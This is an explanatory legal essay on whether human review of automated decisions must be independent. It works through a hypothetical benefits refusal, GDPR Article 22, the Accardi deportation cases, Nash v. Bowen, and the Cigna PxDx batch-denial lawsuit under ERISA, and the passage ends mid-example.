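# Must human review of automated decisions be independent? How courts have tested the question

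## What human review is for and what independence can mean

In human review, a person examines a computer system's decision or recommendation. This can happen before the decision takes effect or afterwards, on appeal. Legislators, insurers and employers often promise human review, and courts in several countries have had to decide what the promise means when an organisation tells or pressures the reviewer to follow the system.

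An invented case shows the difficulty. A benefits office uses a program to assess claims for a hardship payment, and the program refuses one man's claim because his bank balance is €7,400 and the limit is €6,000. An officer reviews the file before the letter goes out. Her manager has told her to uphold refusals unless there is an obvious error, and she sees none because the balance and the limit are both correct. But €2,000 of the money belongs to the man's sister, who sent it to him to pay for their father's funeral, and the office's rules exclude money held for someone else. The officer could learn this from the bank statements in about ten minutes, but her instructions give her no reason to open them, so she upholds the refusal.

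### The purposes of a reviewer

How badly the review failed him depends on what it was for, which lawmakers often don't specify. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, found that over forty US government policies require some human oversight of algorithmic decisions or involvement in them, but that policymakers rarely say what the human should do. The paper lists nine possible roles. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing down a fast system, have little to do with the person affected. Four matter for the man with the funeral money: catching errors, judging his individual case, giving him a hearing and making someone answerable for the result.

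Catching errors is the most obvious of these. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor and, if they didn't answer, began taking their tax refunds and wages. No person was involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. These figures do not come from an experiment, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of cases. Human review that leaves 44 percent of fraud findings wrong is also a poor safeguard. Still, after a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

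Review under the officer's instruction still serves part of this purpose. If the program had recorded the balance as €74,000, she would probably have noticed and corrected it. But her review no longer covers errors that take work to find. This is an odd part of the job to give up, since a second program could catch many of the obvious errors more cheaply than she can.

The instruction serves the purpose of judging the individual case less well. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for that. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that to judge people only by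 scores derived from group data is to value efficiency over recognition of the individual. But if reviewers tailor every result, the office loses the fairness of treating like cases alike, which was one reason to automate. The instruction does not balance individual recognition against this kind of fairness. A special circumstance is almost never an obvious error, because the output is correct on the facts that the program had.

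Whether the man has had a hearing depends on what counts as a hearing. Suppose he had sent a letter about his sister along with his claim, and the officer had read it. Crootof and colleagues describe one view of human dignity on which a decision is more humane simply because a human took part. On that view, the instruction takes nothing from him. They find a weaker version more palatable, in which the human matters because she takes in his circumstances, gives reasons he can dispute and lets him contest the result. On this version he has lost most of the hearing, since his letter can change the outcome only if it exposes an obvious error. The officer can still write reasons for the refusal, but she would be guessing at a justification for a conclusion she did not reach.

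A person's name on a refusal letter may make the refusal easier to accept, even if that person never considered the case. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of written submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions, found frequent calls for human review but little discussion of whether existing review procedures, which were designed to correct human mistakes, would suit the task. Only a few submissions mentioned that human reviewers have biases of their own, or that they are slow and expensive.

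The instruction distorts answerability more than any other purpose of review. The officer's name is on the decision, so someone formally answers for it. Crootof and colleagues argue that it can be legitimate to hold a human in her position responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a result she could not affect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side, that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control and that the law should avoid making the human a scapegoat. In the example, the manager who wrote the instruction and whoever approved it should answer for the result, but the review makes them harder to see.

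### Five meanings of "independent"

"Independent" has at least five meanings, and the officer's review was independent in some of those senses.

She is certainly a different person from the first decision-maker. No person makes an automated decision, so almost any reviewer meets this requirement at this stage. It begins to matter when the man appeals and the office sends the file back to the same officer.

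She plainly lacks freedom from deference. A reviewer defers by giving the original decision weight because it already exists, whether or not the reviewer finds it right, and "uphold unless the error is obvious" is a strong rule of deference. The opposite is fresh (de novo) review, in which the reviewer decides the matter again from the evidence and gives the original decision no weight. She can still use the program's output without deferring. If she knows from experience that the program reads bank balances accurately, she can reasonably rely on its figure of €7,400 as evidence of the balance. But she defers if she upholds the refusal because it is already in the file.

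The power to override, or depart from, the automated output is a separate matter. The officer has it in the practical sense that she can press a button to release the payment, although her manager's instruction lets her do so only for obvious errors. If the manager withdrew the instruction, but the software accepted a changed result only with a code that the supervisor never gave, she would be free to conclude that the man should get his money, but her conclusion would have no effect.

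The reviewer may instead have a button to override the program and no instruction to defer to it, but see only "Refused: savings over limit" on her screen. Without information beyond that output, she has no grounds for overriding the program in this case or any other.

Freedom from pressure or penalty is the hardest of the five to see from outside. An office may give its officers complete files and a working override button, and never tell them how to decide, while the manager counts each officer's overrides and calls in anyone with more than five a month. Or he may allow four minutes for a file when the bank statements take ten to read. Such an officer appears to have everything she needs, but she has good reason to uphold the refusal and may come to do so without anyone telling her to.

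A review is independent when the reviewer reaches a conclusion on the merits and nobody binds or presses her to follow the original decision. A different person, a power to override and access to the evidence are not enough, even together, to make a review independent, but without the power and the evidence an independent conclusion is of little use to the claimant. The five also differ in how easily a claimant can prove them. A staff list may show who reviewed the file, and a memo or training slide may contain an instruction to defer, but pressure may leave no document.

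### Before the decision and on appeal

The officer reviewed the refusal before it took effect, as a step in making the decision, and the man probably did not know about her review. If he appeals, a reviewer looks at a decision that the office has already announced and that he says is wrong.

People usually demand independence more strictly on appeal, with decent reason. By then the office has a decision to defend rather than a draft. If the appeal reviewer presumes that the refusal was right, the man's new evidence, proof of his sister's transfer, has to overcome a conclusion that the office reached without it. The errors that reach an appeal are also the ones the first check missed, so a second check under the same instruction will tend to miss them again. And because only some people appeal, the office can spend more time on each appeal than on each initial claim.

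The weakness in this reasoning is that a strict appeal does not help people who never appeal, and someone who needs a hardship payment may not be able to wait for an appeal. An office that makes only a nominal check beforehand and relies on a careful appeal afterwards leaves claimants to find its errors.

### The European starting rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, deals with both kinds of review in Article 22. Article 22(1) gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller (the organisation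 responsible for the processing) to provide safeguards. These include "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", and the rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22(1) covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22(1) does not apply, and neither does the right to human intervention in Article 22(3). An organisation could therefore try to avoid the whole article by adding a token human reviewer.

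The Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, ruled out "fabricating human involvement" in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data.

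The Article 29 Working Party used almost the same wording for review that a person requests after the decision, saying that the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". It added that the assessment at this later stage should also be thorough and consider any further information the person provides. Neither passage contains an express rule on deference or pressure, and neither the passages nor Article 22 describe the reviewer as "independent".

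The officer's review is a borderline case under these texts. The Article 29 Working Party counts denial of a social benefit as a legal effect, so the refusal has the kind of effect Article 22 requires. The office would argue that the officer has authority to change results and sometimes does. The man could reply that authority limited to obvious errors is not authority over the decision in his case, and that she never looked at his bank statements. His point about the statements seems stronger, because the guidelines expressly call for considering all the relevant data, while his other point depends on reading "authority" to rule out deference. The guidelines are advisory, and courts ultimately decide what Article 22 means.

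The text of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. In March 2026 the first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. A revised draft addressed automated processing again in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy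 concerns*, so the existing text still applies.

The European wording does not mention independence, and there are three possible answers to whether the law should require it. The first is that it should, because a reviewer who must follow the original decision adds nothing to it. The second is that it is enough for the reviewer to have real authority and give the decision real consideration, even if they give the automated output some weight. The third is that reliable outcomes matter more than independent reviewers, so courts and regulators should look first at how often the whole process gets decisions wrong.

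## Accardi v. Shaughnessy: a board told what to decide

Long before automation, American courts dealt with a reviewer under orders in a deportation case. Joseph Accardi, an Italian, entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. In 1947 the government began proceedings to deport him, and he did not dispute that it had grounds. He asked the Attorney General to suspend the deportation. The law allowed this for people of good moral character who had lived in the country for seven years, or whose removal would cause serious economic harm to close family.

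The Attorney General had delegated such decisions through regulations. A hearing officer recommended refusing Accardi, and the Acting Commissioner of Immigration agreed in July 1952. Accardi appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members the Attorney General appointed and could dismiss at will. The Board ruled against him in April 1953, and his wife went to court. She alleged that in October 1952, while the appeal was pending, the Attorney General had announced a plan to deport "unsavory characters" and had drawn up a confidential list of a hundred names, including Accardi's, which the Department of Justice then circulated to the Board.

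### The rule of 1954

The lower courts rejected Accardi's petition without hearing evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). The regulations told the Board to exercise the Attorney General's discretion when it considered appeals, and separately allowed him to review its decisions. The majority reasoned that this review would be pointless if the Board only relayed his wishes, and that anyone who holds discretion must use it "according to his own understanding and conscience". The Attorney General could overrule the Board afterwards, but he could not dictate its decision while the regulations stood.

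The majority thought it was enough to allege that the Attorney General had made his wishes about pending cases known to subordinates. The petition did not claim that he had ordered the Board to refuse anyone, but the majority thought it would be "naive to expect such a heavy-handed way of doing things". Accardi's lawyers had also offered to prove that the Commissioner of Immigration told an earlier lawyer that he could do nothing because Accardi's name was on the list.

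Accardi won only a chance to prove his allegation. If he succeeded, the Board would have to hear his case again and ignore the list, but it could still rule against him. The majority took no position on whether he deserved to stay.

Justice Jackson, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had given the power to suspend deportation to the Attorney General alone. The Board was part of his staff, so a refusal was legally his own decision whichever subordinate made it, and it did not matter that he had "overinfluenced" them. The majority answered this well by pointing out that the regulations gave the Board its own discretion. But the majority's rule protected that discretion only while the regulations granted it, and the Attorney General, who had written them, could rewrite them. An agency that never gives its reviewers discretion of their own doesn't break the 1954 rule by telling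 them what to decide.

### The proof of 1955

At the hearing that followed, eight witnesses testified about the list, including the Board's members and James McGranery, who had been Attorney General in October 1952. They said there had been a deportation program but no list as such. One of the five Board members had known that the program covered Accardi, three had learned of it only after their decision, and one couldn't say. Nobody in the Department had approached any of the members about it. The trial judge found that the members had decided on the merits, free from dictation.

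An appeals court disagreed because it thought the Attorney General's statements had influenced the members unconsciously. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding by six votes to two in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). The majority described the theory of subconscious pressure as speculation that could not outweigh uncontradicted testimony.

Accardi lost under the rule his own case had established. The evidence against him came largely from the people he accused of giving in, who still owed their jobs to the Attorney General. They may well have told the truth, but a person who gave in without realising it would give the same testimony, as would a reviewer who has come to rely on a program's output without noticing. An appeals court can reject a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong, so the 1955 ruling does not make unconscious influence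 irrelevant. It does mean that a claimant needs stronger evidence than a plausible account of human psychology.

Justice Black, in dissent, thought the record already contained evidence that the Attorney General had influenced the Board. On the day the Board refused Accardi, the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, issued a press release calling Accardi a racketeer. The Board had no evidence of racketeering and had itself found that Accardi was considered a person of good moral character. Black also pointed out that the government could not name one person in the program who had finally won discretionary relief. In the closest case, the Board had recommended suspending a man's deportation. The Department then announced disciplinary action against the hearing officer for not gathering enough damaging information about the man, and the Board granted a rehearing.

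That last episode is troubling, but the Department announced it two years after the Board refused Accardi, so it is weak evidence of the pressure on the members in 1953. The absence of successful applicants is also hard to interpret without knowing how many had applied and how often the Board granted relief to others. Release rates later became important evidence in a challenge to immigration detention in New York.

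### Asking officials what they were thinking

Black also objected that the trial judge should not have based his finding on the Board members' accounts of their own reasoning. He cited United States v. Morgan (1941), in which the Supreme Court disapproved of probing how an official had reached a decision, as it would of probing the mind of a judge. The Court kept this as the general rule in Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), a dispute over a highway through a park in Memphis, but said a court may question officials if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if there is no adequate record of why they decided as they did.

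The main obstacle to proving deference in US public law is that a claimant needs evidence of improper behaviour before she can question the reviewer, who is often the person who has that evidence. The exception for a missing record may not help her either, because an agency that uses software to draft reasons for every file can produce a record of each decision even when the reviewer only signed it.

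But the rule protects an official's reasoning, and a manager's instruction is not part of anyone's reasoning. If the man in the hardship-payment example could get hold of the order to uphold refusals unless there was an obvious error, he could rely on it as direct evidence of a kind that Accardi lacked, and would not need to ask the officer what she thought.

Black's approach would also have stopped the government from defending itself with the Board members' denials. He would have asked whether the Attorney General's publicity had put the Board in a position where nobody could expect a fair hearing from it. The majority did not adopt that question, but it is a better one for courts to ask about human review, because instructions, incentives and workloads leave more evidence than reviewers' thoughts do.

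### Two neighbouring rules

Accardi complained that the Board was following orders from above. A reviewer may also be unwilling to correct her own earlier work. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that problem in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), which required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments. The Court held that an official with some earlier involvement in the case could conduct the hearing, but should not have taken part in the determination under review. The Board in Accardi's case would have met this requirement, since other officials had made the decision he appealed, but the requirement would not have protected him from pressure on the Board.

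English law forbids a decision-maker to act under another's dictation, even if nobody has given an order. In Lavender v. Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to extract minerals from farmland. His policy was to refuse if the agriculture minister objected. The court set the refusal aside because the decision legally belonged to the housing minister and he had let the agriculture minister make it. Cirell and Bennett mention Lavender in *The CPAs Achilles heel* as an example of the principle that a public body should not ordinarily adopt a policy of doing what another body wants. A reviewer can therefore break the English rule by choosing to follow someone else, whereas Accardi had to show that a superior had dictated the result.

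### Pressure through statistics

Managers can also put pressure on reviewers by setting targets. In the US Social Security system, people refused benefits by a state agency can appeal to an administrative law judge employed by the federal agency that runs the system. In 1975 these judges had a backlog of more than 100,000 cases. Managers began reviewing the judges' closed cases, set monthly production goals, and tracked each judge's reversal rate, the share of cases in which the judge overturned a refusal. *Social Security Administration Policies for Managing Its Administrative Law Judges*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said the judges generally believed such measures interfered with their independence. Simon Nash, who ran the hearings office in Buffalo, protested, lost that position, and sued.

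He lost in *Nash v. Bowen* (1989), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. The court allowed the agency to review closed cases to bring later decisions into line with its policy and its reading of the law, as long as it did not interfere with pending cases. It also allowed the production goals. The trial judge had found that the recommended 26 decisions every four weeks was a reasonable goal rather than a fixed quota, and that it did not determine how a judge should decide any particular case.

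Assuming a forty-hour week, twenty-six decisions in four weeks allows about six hours for each. The court approved only "reasonable" goals, so a claimant could still challenge a goal that allowed four minutes per file.

The court was more worried about reversal rates. It agreed with the trial judge that coercing judges to lower them would, if shown, be "a clear infringement of decisional independence". A judge can decide 26 cases a month and grant all of them or none, but she can lower her reversal rate only by refusing more people. If her manager insists on a rate of 50 percent and she concludes that seven of her ten claimants qualify for benefits, she must refuse two of the seven, whatever their evidence. A target for the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer's conclusion matches the automated output, has the same effect. The litigation over the insurer UnitedHealth's nH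 Predict program raises a similar question about staff targets tied to an algorithm's prediction.

Nash couldn't prove the coercion, although there was political pressure. Congress had expressed concern about how often the judges reversed refusals, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a similar challenge by the judges' association. Nash also had evidence of pressure on judges in New Orleans and in Fort Smith, Arkansas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (1989), which argued the agency's side, the trial judge found that the pressure in New Orleans "did not come only from the agency" but from the local judge in charge, whom the agency reprimanded. The word "only" suggests that some of the pressure did come from the agency.

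The agency relied on a handwritten note from 1982 in which the official in charge of hearings wrote that the goal was to improve quality and consistency, not to reduce reversal rates, though he assumed the rates would fall as a result. The agency also had statistics linking errors to unusually high and low reversal rates, which gave it a legitimate reason to look more closely at those judges. The Second Circuit accepted the trial judge's finding that there had been no "direct pressure" to maintain a fixed percentage. This approach was less suspicious than the Supreme Court's in 1954, because judges who know that their managers expect fewer reversals can feel pressure without being given a number.

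The Second Circuit also left open whether federal law protects the judges' independence beyond their secure tenure, pay and exemption from performance appraisals. A benefits officer or an insurer's employee may have none of these protections.

### Is an algorithm like a superior officer?

An algorithm can't dismiss or promote anyone, so its output is not dictation of the kind Accardi alleged. A reviewer who is free to disagree but accepts too many wrong outputs may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Automation bias is a serious problem, but it is different from a superior telling the reviewer what to decide.

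The situation is different if a manager tells the reviewer to follow the output. The manager is a superior, and the instruction and the output together determine each person's result as surely as a name on a list would. In one respect the claimant's complaint is stronger than Accardi's, because perhaps no official has considered the claimant's case. McGranery testified that he had investigated Accardi and concluded that Accardi was a racketeer, so the official with the legal power had at least formed a view. This fitted Jackson's argument that the refusal was really the Attorney General's own.

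The complaint is weaker in another respect. The Attorney General had singled out particular people, while an instruction to follow a program applies to everyone and need not reflect hostility to anyone. The agency can reply that the instruction is a general rule, and that agencies may lawfully bind their staff with such rules. That is true of many instructions. The Second Circuit held that even administrative law judges are subordinate to the head of their agency on policy and the interpretation of law, and that reasonable uniformity among their decisions is desirable.

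An English dispute shows how far this reply can go. Under the Audit Commission's rules, a council could not be rated above "weak" overall if a separate inspectorate gave it no stars for social services. The London borough of Ealing had enough points for "good" but fell two grades because of this rule (Cirell and Bennett, 2005, *Curtain falls on Ealing review*). Kenny reported in *Audit Commission's judgement was wrong, High Court rules* that the judge found the commission had failed to apply its own mind and called the downgrading "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision".

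The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council* (2005) and found no unlawful delegation. The commission had lawfully decided to "adopt certain principles", as Taylor reported in the magazine *Community Care*. An agency could cite the decision to defend a rule that a score above a certain level means refusal.

The argument has some force where the law lets the agency choose its own criteria. The Audit Commission, for example, was deciding what should count towards its grades, and it relied on an inspectorate with a statutory duty to assess social services. The argument has much less force on review, because a reviewer has to find out whether the original decision was right, and she can't do that under a rule that treats it as right.

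A rule sets out which facts matter and what follows from them. It becomes dictation when it fixes the result regardless of what the reviewer finds. In the hardship-payment example, the officer must apply the €6,000 limit even if she thinks it is too low. But her manager's instruction prevents her from applying another of the office's own rules, which excludes money held for someone else.

It would be easier to defend an instruction to accept the program's figure for the balance unless the claimant offers evidence against it. The officer could still depart from the figure, and English courts generally accept a policy if the authority remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. But the instruction would be fair only if the office told the claimant which figure it had used and gave him a chance to respond to it.

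## Cigna's batch denials and the no-deference rule on appeal

Patients covered by the American health insurer Cigna say its doctors signed refusals without opening the patients' files. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compared the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses that Cigna's coverage policies accepted as a reason for it. If they matched, the claim moved toward payment, and if not, it went to company doctors, known as medical directors, who could refuse such claims in batches.

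The news organisation ProPublica described the system in March 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At one minute each, the reviews would have taken about 5,000 hours.

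Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory". It pointed to Alan Muney, its former chief medical officer, who helped develop PxDx and explained in the same article that the system was a cheap way to find claims Cigna already had a right to refuse. Muney also said his team had built something similar at UnitedHealthcare. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. It said the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate but gave no figure of its own.

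In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", although it admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the label matters little here. If a doctor signs refusals without reading them, the effect on patients is the same whether a program or a clerk with a checklist prepared them.

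### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The lawsuit began in California in July 2023. By the main ruling, it had six plaintiffs, led by Suzanne Kisting-Leung, and rested mostly on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on benefits that private employers provide. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna had promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but used PxDx to decide instead.

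On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to throw out the case. His ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors actually did, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

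All six plaintiffs lost their claim for benefits because none had identified a term in their plan that entitled them to the treatment. Kisting-Leung came closest by quoting Cigna's coverage policy, which listed circumstances in which an ultrasound like hers was medically necessary. The judge said the policy was a set of guidelines for handling claims, not the plan. He allowed the plaintiffs to try again, but they chose not to, so the case is no longer about whether Cigna owed anyone money for a particular test.

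Kisting-Leung and two others also lost their claims about the use of PxDx. The judge could consider evidence on these claims because Cigna disputed whether PxDx had affected the three plaintiffs at all. A Cigna doctor, Julie Kessel, stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient, and that Cigna had no such letters for them. In an earlier filing, Cigna had given other reasons for two of the refusals, citing records that showed Kisting-Leung's plan didn't cover the service and another plaintiff's medical records had never arrived. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence of this, and the judge accepted Kessel's account.

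This result is difficult for claimants because the insurer holds nearly all the records that could show how it handled a claim. A person who suspects that no human considered her case may have to prove which system processed it before a court will examine what any human reviewer did.

Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, filed two of his three claims too late. The plaintiffs themselves said he received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, although Cigna has since denied sending it. His third claim survived because its time limit depended on when he actually knew about the alleged breach, and he said he learned of it only from ProPublica's article.

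The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. Rentsch and two other plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Abdulhussein Abbas, can argue that Cigna broke its duty under ERISA to follow the plan. Cigna argued that a medical director had made each decision, since the complaint itself described doctors using the system. Drozd rejected this argument, even assuming he should defer to Cigna's reading of the plan. He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan's promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

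Dababneh and Abbas can also rely on a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employee benefits, but not those that regulate insurance. The judge thought the California law regulates insurance because it changes the bargains that insurers can offer. Insurers can't offer Californians a lower premium in return for letting something other than a health professional decide. The judge's reasoning may help defend newer state laws on insurers' use of AI.

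If the plaintiffs win, the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims. Whether that order could cover everyone affected depends partly on whether the court lets the case proceed as a class action. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked for a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The two sides had agreed to coordinate evidence gathering with Snyder v. Cigna, a similar suit in Connecticut, and expected to argue the merits only after the court ruled on the class.

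Cigna had already objected to a class in the scheduling report, arguing that each test has its own coverage policy and that the reason for a refusal differs from claim to claim. This is an awkward argument for a company defending batch refusals, because differences between claims gave doctors a reason to look at them separately. Cigna could answer that the coverage policies had already taken those differences into account. Some of its other points are stronger. For example, many patients who used doctors in Cigna's network should never have received a bill for the refused test, so they may have lost nothing.

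### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Drozd also relied on the review time. He wrote that if the doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm. Review time is attractive evidence for a court because software can record it automatically and nobody has to ask a doctor what she was thinking.

An average can mislead, though. A doctor who spends ten minutes studying the policy on one blood test and then refuses 500 claims with the same code mismatch also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. If her only task is to confirm that the codes don't match, this is a sensible way to do it, because she doesn't need to reread the policy for each claim.

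But she has not found out whether any of the 500 patients needed the test. Cigna's best answer is that its policies list in advance which diagnoses make a test necessary, so a code mismatch leaves nothing to decide. But Cigna won dismissal of the benefits claims partly because its coverage policy is not the plan. If a patient can't use the policy to prove that the plan covers a test, Cigna can't assume that a mismatch under the policy settles whether the test is medically necessary under the plan. It would need to show that the plan makes the policy binding on that question.

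The time figure is much better evidence that a review wasn't real than that one was. The officer in the hardship-payment example could spend an hour on a file and still uphold the refusal because her manager told her to. An insurer worried about its average could also make doctors wait thirty seconds before the software accepted a signature, which would raise the average without improving any decisions.

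A court should therefore compare the time doctors spent on each claim with the work they were supposed to do, such as opening the patient's file and reading the relevant page. It should check whether they spent longer on complicated claims than on simple ones. It should also ask how long they spent on each batch, since Cigna may be able to show that its doctors did some of their thinking before they reached the individual claims. If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the plaintiffs hardly need this extra evidence to show that nobody read the files, though they would need it if the figure were two or three minutes.

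### An appeal without deference

The clearest rule on independent review in US law applies when a patient appeals a denial. Under a Department of Labor regulation on employee benefit claims, 29 CFR 2560.503-1(h), a health plan covered by ERISA must provide an appeal that "does not afford deference to the initial adverse benefit determination". The person who decides the appeal cannot be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate.

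The regulation also requires the reviewer to take account of everything the claimant submits, including material that the first decision-maker never saw. If the refusal depended on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training. Again, this can't be someone the plan consulted the first time or that person's subordinate. The same requirements apply to disability plans.

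This goes well beyond Goldberg v. Kelly, where the Supreme Court excluded only an official who had taken part in the decision under review. It is close to a right to fresh review inside the insurance company. The manager's instruction in the hardship-payment example would plainly break such a rule if he gave it to the officer hearing the appeal.

The ban on subordinates prevents a junior doctor from having to overrule her own boss, but the first doctor and the appeal reviewer can still both work for a manager who wants fewer claims paid. The ban would not have helped Accardi, for the same reason.

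Another part of the regulation addresses some of that pressure. Since April 2018, disability plans may not base decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a person is to support refusing benefits. The rule covers medical and vocational experts as well as claims staff, and a similar rule applies to most employer health plans. Simon Nash, the Social Security judge, had complained of similar pressure to reverse fewer refusals.

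It is less clear whether the rule stops an insurer from rewarding staff for agreeing with a program. PxDx sent doctors the claims it had marked for possible refusal, so a bonus for agreeing with it would reward refusals. But if a program recommends payment in 70 percent of cases, an insurer could say it was rewarding consistency. A claimant would have to show that the bonus made reviewers more likely to support refusals, perhaps because nobody checked payments nearly as carefully as refusals.

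None of this applies directly to the batch sign-offs by Cigna's doctors, because those were first decisions, not appeals. In the *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the plaintiffs argued that they could sue without completing Cigna's appeals because it had failed to follow ERISA's claims procedures. Drozd dismissed the benefits claims on other grounds and didn't decide the point. The plaintiffs' surviving ERISA claim rests on the plan's promise of a medical director, so under a plan without that promise they might have only the state law to rely on.

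### When the insurer both decides and pays

A patient who loses her internal appeal can go to court, but the court might not decide her claim afresh. If the plan gives the insurer discretion to decide claims, as many do, the judge usually asks only whether the insurer's final decision was reasonable. The court then defers to the appeal reviewer, even though the regulation forbids that reviewer to defer to the first decision. If the internal appeal was a formality, the patient may never get an independent decision.

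The Supreme Court considered the limits of this deference in Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn (2008). Wanda Glenn worked for the retailer Sears and had a serious heart condition. MetLife both ran the company's disability plan and paid the benefits. It paid Glenn for two years and encouraged her to apply for federal disability benefits, which she received after the Social Security Administration found that she could not work. MetLife then stopped paying, saying she could do a desk job.

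The Court held that an insurer in this position has a conflict of interest, since every claim it refuses saves it money. It said judges should still defer, but should weigh the conflict along with other evidence about whether the insurer acted reasonably. In Glenn's case, the evidence showed that MetLife had emphasised one medical report that favoured refusal and had not given its own experts all the relevant material. The Court upheld a ruling in her favour.

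Under the judgment, the conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions. It may count for almost nothing if the insurer keeps claims staff apart from those concerned with its finances, or penalises inaccurate decisions regardless of whom they benefit. A target for agreeing with a program would not meet that last condition, because a human reviewer could reach the target by accepting the program's mistakes.

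Glenn makes the insurer's incentives relevant but does not require an independent reviewer. It also has less force where an employer funds the plan and hires an insurer only to administer it, because each denial then saves the employer's money. The insurer may still want to please its client, however.

Some appeals courts have looked more closely at what the reviewer did. In D.K. v. United Behavioral Health (2023), an insurer stopped paying for a teenage girl's residential psychiatric care. Her parents appealed repeatedly and sent in opinions from doctors who had treated her. The insurer's reviewers upheld the refusal without explaining why they disagreed with those doctors. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, ruled for the family. It also declined to uphold the decision based on internal notes that the insurer had left out of its refusal letters.

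The family didn't have to prove that anyone had deferred to the first refusal. They could point to letters they already had that didn't address their evidence, which is much easier than proving what influenced a reviewer. But an insurer can meet this standard by writing a better letter, even if the reviewer had already decided the result.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Michigan and Ohio, took a different approach in Shelby County Health Care Corp. v. Majestic Star Casino (2009). The plan gave an employer discretion to decide claims, but the court concluded that an outside claims firm had really made the decision, so it gave the refusal no deference. The reasoning resembles that of the first Accardi ruling, which was that whoever holds discretion must be the one to use it. A patient could argue by analogy that an insurer loses its claim to deference if software made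 the decision and a doctor merely signed it. The judge would then decide for herself what the plan required, which would be a considerable penalty for the insurer.

### Using the same program again

The regulation requires a different person to decide the appeal but has no rule on whether that person may use the same software. Suppose a woman has a bowel disease that stops her from absorbing vitamin D. Her clinic orders a vitamin D test but enters only the code for tiredness, which the insurer's policy doesn't accept as a reason for the test. The program flags the claim and a doctor denies it. When she appeals, a doctor from another department runs the same program on the same codes and gets the same result.

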